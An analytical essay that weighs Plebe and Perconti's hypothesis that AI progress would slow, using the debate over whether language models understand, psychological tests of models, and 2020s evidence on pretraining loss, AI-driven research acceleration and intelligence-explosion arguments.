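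Titus's main example is a psychological test. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia found in 2017 that simple word-prediction models make the same mistake, and suggested that people may reason in a similar way. Titus replies that words like those in the description often occur near "feminist", so the models can give this answer without understanding what a feminist is. She thinks the same explanation covers ChatGPT, and prefers it because it is simpler.

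One reply is that tracking word statistics is the same as tracking meaning. Titus rejects it because people who talk about chairs are responding to chairs, not just to the word. She takes more seriously the idea that a network might learn to track meaning because this helps it predict text. To test the idea, researchers would have to find the part of the network that stands for some meaning, change it, and see whether the output changes accordingly. They would also have to show that word statistics explain the result less well. The only relevant study she found used a network that had received extra training on hand-labelled examples of the structure the researchers were looking for.

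Plebe, Perconti and their co-authors reply briefly to Titus in *Narrative coherence in neural language models* (Acciai, Guerrisi and colleagues, 2025), where they list her among those who see language models as mere predictors of the next word. They suggest that this view commits the "redescription fallacy", which means judging what a system can do from a description that doesn't settle the question. The charge is only partly fair, because Titus does ask what happens inside the network. But when she has no evidence about that, she relies on the fact that its training rewarded prediction. That fact doesn't rule out understanding, since natural selection rewarded only reproduction and still produced animals that understand things. *Modelling Language* (2024) similarly argues that calling language models mere models of their training text puts too much weight on the training task, because the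 models generalise from the text and can pick up the conventions behind it.

Her appeal to simplicity is also weaker than it looks. In Linda's case, the statistical explanation is specific and easy to check. But a statistical explanation of a long answer to a question nobody has asked before would have to include patterns so complicated that it is hard to say why they are simpler than meanings.

There is now some evidence of the kind she asked for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had a model complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that stood for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The simplest explanation is that the model was using a representation of the state.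 This is a single example, but the researchers had not trained the model to have such a representation.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "understanding". *A Critical Analysis* uses the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, which is knowing how words relate to other words, and referential competence, which is being able to apply them to things. Someone may know a lot about aardvarks without being able to point one out. Language models trained only on text have inferential competence, but Titus requires referential competence as well. She is right that fluent text doesn't prove understanding, and Perconti and Plebe's history of the debate doesn't refute this. But she goes too far in assuming by default that the models don't understand.

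Titus takes no position on consciousness, which other philosophers still debate. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) holds that language models really do grasp meaning, though unconsciously, while Masi holds in *No Consciousness?* (2026) that meaning requires consciousness.

### Psychological tests for language models

For decades, psychologists used computer programs as models of the mind. Acciai and Plebe want to do the reverse and use psychologists' methods to study language models, whose design is fairly simple but doesn't explain what they can do. This field is already called "machine psychology". In one of the studies they review, Michal Kosinski tested whether models can work out what another person believes. In a typical task, a character has read the incorrect label on a container but hasn't looked inside. Kosinski rewrote the tasks so that models couldn't rely on having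 read the originals. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of them, about as many as a six-year-old. Others disputed the result, including Tomer Ullman, who found that trivial changes to the tasks made models fail.

Acciai and Plebe think that such results make it increasingly hard to deny that models understand. They are inferring understanding from behaviour, which Titus warns against, and the failures Ullman reports show why this is risky.

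Acciai and Plebe recognise the risk of anthropomorphism. They describe how Robert Leib, a philosophy professor, enrolled GPT-3 as a student under the name Kermit and published more than 500 pages of their conversations. GPT-3 produced the word "exoanthropology" for what they were doing, and falsely attributed it to Wikipedia. But Acciai and Plebe think that avoiding human terms altogether would be a greater mistake. Researchers who studied animals avoided them for much of the twentieth century, and reconsidered after serious setbacks. Acciai and Plebe recommend a "constructive anthropomorphism", which borrows psychology's concepts and tests while remembering that the subject isn't human. One difficulty is that nobody has checked that these tests measure what they should in language models, as psychologists spend years doing for people.

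### Autobiographies without a life

Acciai, Guerrisi, Plebe and their colleagues applied this approach to storytelling. Psychologists rate the coherence of autobiographical stories from 0 to 3 on context (are the time and place clear?), chronology (can a listener put the events in order?) and theme (does the story develop its subject and reach some resolution?). High totals are associated with a well-integrated sense of self. The researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play a patient talking to a therapist and to recount a recent event in about 300 words. They varied the patient's name, gender and age (from 3 to 52) and the mood of the story, and collected 2,010 stories from each model. They scored all the stories automatically, using a version of GPT-3.5 trained further on stories that psychologists had scored.

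| Average score | Context | Chronology | Theme | Total (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| People, from an earlier study | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The researchers conclude that the models' overall coherence matches that of people, but the figures support this less well than they suggest. GPT-4 is well above the human average, and GPT-3.5 matches it only because two opposite trends cancel out. People mostly develop the skills for telling a coherent story from adolescence onward, but the models did best when they played young children. GPT-4 averaged 6.3 as a young child and 5.5 as a 52-year-old, while GPT-3.5 fell from 5.5 to 3.1. The overall averages seem to weight the twelve ages equally, and six of those are 11 or below. Sad stories were more coherent than neutral ones, as in people, and gender made no difference. On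 the question of a self, the researchers say only that the models can talk as if they had a stable identity.

Everything also depends on the automatic rater, and the paper gives no figure for its accuracy. Acciai and others had tested similar raters in *Neural language models as content analysis tools in psychology* (2025), and Acciai (2025), in *Large Language Models as Cognitive and Psychology Tools*, a thesis that Plebe supervised, reports detailed figures for what appears to be the same work. It compares each rater's scores $\hat{x}_s$ with the researchers' own scores $x_s$ over a set of stories $S$:

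$$\text{accuracy}=100\left(1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(\frac{\hat{x}_s-x_s}{3}\right)^2\right)$$

| Rater | Context | Chronology | Theme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older OpenAI model with extra training | 66.8% | 72.3% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 69.1% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 73.9% |
| Five psychologists (range) | 80.0–92.2% | 74.8–81.1% | 72.2–79.3% | 88.3–92.2% |

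These percentages are less impressive than they look. A rater who gave every story the midpoint, 1.5, would be at most 1.5 points off and so would get at least 75 percent on each dimension. Six of the models' nine percentages on single dimensions are below that. The overall percentages are higher, probably because they are based on total scores, in which errors on different dimensions can cancel out. The model with extra training had also learned from the researchers' own scores, the same standard that the test used, and Acciai says it may simply have copied their habits.

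The psychologists, who were new to the method, did not agree among themselves either. All five gave the same overall score to only one of the 30 stories they rated. Some of the difference between GPT-4 and people could therefore come from the raters rather than the stories. The researchers could find out how much by having psychologists score a sample of the 4,020 stories by hand.

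## The hypothesis revised and compared with the record (2020 to 2026)

Plebe and Perconti returned to their hypothesis in a 2020 chapter, *Plurality: The End of Singularity?* By then deep learning had brought on what many called an AI renaissance. Plebe and Perconti were still sceptical of the singularity hypothesis but now allowed for a different, "pluralistic" kind of singularity.

They have two kinds of plurality in mind. AI consists of many subdomains, and combining them can produce abilities that none of them has separately. Intelligence is also spreading through society, in smart devices and over the internet, and this creates what they call the "bearer problem". Beliefs and statements normally belong to someone, but Plebe and Perconti imagine a future in which content is detached from whoever produced it. For example, a search engine might answer a medical question by merging five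 web pages whose authors never gave that answer and might reject it. They think such a future would lead more to "broken intelligence", which nobody owns or uses, than to superintelligence.

In 2020, Plebe and Perconti keep the idea behind their 2012 formula, that intelligence has many parts. In the formula, each newly discovered part widened the gap between machines and people, but in the 2020 chapter, combining the parts produces new abilities. Their main forecast is now about where progress leads instead of how it slows. They had also written in 2012 that nobody had built a system able to design a new algorithm. The 2020 chapter cites six papers from 2017 and 2018 on software that writes or improves other software.

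The forecast about ownership fits the record poorly so far. The most capable systems of 2026 belong to a few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and people use them constantly. The bearer problem fits better, since it is often unclear who, if anyone, vouches for a chatbot's answer.

The subdomains are harder to judge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. That sounds more like one general ability than an assembly of parts, but the results are uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

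Having many AI systems instead of one doesn't settle how fast AI will improve, because systems with different owners could still speed up one another's development. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also reject the idea of a single giant mind, but they still expect an intelligence explosion, one that is plural and social.

Plebe and Perconti published the book *The Future of the Artificial Mind* in 2021. According to the accompanying biographical note, Plebe was by then studying why deep learning had taken off and how it affects philosophers and cognitive scientists.

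### What became of the three cases

The slowdown in machine vision ended in 2012, the year the original chapter appeared. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, where a program gets five guesses, from 1,000 categories, at the main object in a photograph. Their network failed on 15.3 percent of the pictures, and the best rival on 26.2 percent. By 2015 a network from Microsoft failed on 3.6 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person. In 2011 Plebe and Perconti had complained that no discovery since the 1980s compared with the early work on edges. That is hard to say after 2012, although they could correctly reply that naming objects is only a small part of vision.

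The language case turned out even worse for Plebe and Perconti. Language models still predict the next word, as Elman's network did in 1990, but they use the transformer and far more text and computing power. The business professor Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick's definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people. Plebe and Perconti had said in 2012 that a theory of intelligence had to include both, so they could still say that the remaining gap is where they expected it, though they did not expect machines to get this far without closing it.

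Brain simulation comes closest to their forecast. In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues simulated about 31,000 nerve cells from a rat's cortex, using descendants of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million cells on the Fugaku supercomputer. An increase of about 300 times in ten years isn't slow, but a bigger simulation doesn't necessarily explain more. The largest detailed map of the mouse cortex, which the MICrONS project published in the same year, covers one cubic millimetre, so the modellers had to estimate most of the wiring. A wiring map also doesn't directly give the strength of each connection, which matters a great deal in Plebe's thought experiment about V1. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but by 2025 no simulation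 reproduced everything the worm does.

So AI progress sped up while the understanding of the brain stayed far behind, as one would expect if engineers didn't need that understanding. Plebe had said in 2019 that neuroscience explained little of deep learning's success. The slowdown hypothesis may be a fairly good description of the effort to reproduce a brain but a poor forecast for AI. Even the description may not stay accurate, because the MICrONS researchers relied on deep learning to trace the cells in their images, and better AI could make such maps much cheaper.

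### How fast language models are improving

Developers can measure how well each new model does Elman's task. They let it read text it hasn't seen before and calculate its loss, or log-perplexity:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it, and $N$ is the number of pieces. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent.

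METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, the loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 (0.12) than in the three years before (0.07). The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now puts the ratio between the two rates at roughly 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

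Even the low end of that range is the opposite of a slowdown. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws the modest conclusion that training on text has not reached a plateau, and this seems safe. But the sevenfold figure makes the change in AI as a whole look larger than it was, partly because the earlier line was so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. (He also passes on a worry of Toby Ord's that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it.)

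OpenAI's models improved in those three years. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't include that stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose developers publish the weights. Among those with equal loss, capability rose about half as fast as among the best such models.

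The reverse also happened in 2026, when the loss fell sharply but broader measures showed no matching break. These include the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to think a problem through, and that progress in this can raise test scores even when the loss barely changes. The long flat stretch is as relevant to the slowdown hypothesis as the break, because anyone who had watched only the loss until 2025 would have concluded that AI was slowing down, when progress had moved to another part of training. Plebe and Perconti's three cases could mislead in the same way, since each follows a single line of work.

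### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Yudkowsky's objection depended on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and the sevenfold figure doesn't show that this loop caused the break. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of human research took effect at once, and there was spare computing power to use. Pachocki's forecast fits this reading. Lorica reports that he expects a burst of better training methods, with AI contributing, as early as 2027, so he probably doesn't think such a burst explains the earlier break.

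More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop it. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

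In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI assistants then. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and each company has sped up only once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Other measures also sped up too early for AI assistants to be the obvious cause. METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length used to double every seven months, but among models from 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models,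 though one of its four measures, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, shows none.

METR's researchers had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and I expect AI accounts for at least some of the speed-up at Anthropic.

An explosion would require the pace to keep rising, so a single doubling is not one, even if AI caused all of it. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

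Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, divides the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the new evidence greatly strengthens the link from capability to labour. He thinks it strengthens the link from labour to effort less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. He says that a doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage could still appear later. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought but "far from inevitable".

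### Where the work gets stuck

Thorstad explains bottlenecks with simple arithmetic. If a fraction $p$ of a job goes $s$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

When $p$ is nine-tenths, the job can never go more than ten times faster, however large $s$ becomes.

Anthropic's programmers may already be an example. METR's *Notes* cite the company's figure that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, while the overall pace has only about doubled. Suppose that coding was 57 percent of the work and now goes eight times faster. The formula then gives an overall speedup of 2. Making the coding instantaneous would raise this only to 2.3, so most further gains would have to come from automating the rest. Some of the extra code may also not be useful. Another of the notes reports that project maintainers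 would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard set of automatic tests.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

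This is the best recent support for Plebe and Perconti's central idea. Models beat one test after another, and after each success people notice something the test left out. New processes keep appearing similarly in the 2012 formula. But new requirements widen the gap only if people discover them faster than machines meet them. The formula assumes that machines improve at each process at a steady pace, whereas the length of the tasks that models complete in METR's tests has been doubling every few months.

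### Whether the growth can last

Thorstad reaches a conclusion much like Plebe and Perconti's, but his argument doesn't rely on the history of neuroscience, so the success of deep learning doesn't weaken it in the same way. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that its growth would keep accelerating until machines were far beyond us, and he thinks so strong a claim needs equally strong evidence.

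Rapid growth often flattens out. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad also argues that research gets harder over time because the easiest discoveries are made first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks using AI systems as researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem, whoever works on it.

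One reply is that AI researchers could speed up progress even as ideas get harder to find, if their numbers grew fast enough. Chips doubled about every two years, so the eighteenfold fall was spread over roughly 21 doublings, and each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the last. The number of AI researchers, unlike the number of human ones, could grow as chips improve. If each doubling enlarged the research workforce by more than 14 percent, the doublings would come faster and faster.

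The reply answers the claim that diminishing returns are enough to prevent an explosion. It doesn't show that one will happen, because new chips also need factories, energy and materials, which more researchers can't supply at once. Returns can also fall much more steeply than they did for chips, as they have in the search for new drugs. One of Thorstad's objections to Chalmers also applies to the speed-up at Anthropic. Chalmers had supported his argument with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability led to an enormously better machine. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point, from a time when there were still easy discoveries to make. The doubling of 2026 is also a single data point, though a much more relevant one, and the next few years should show whether the pace doubles again.
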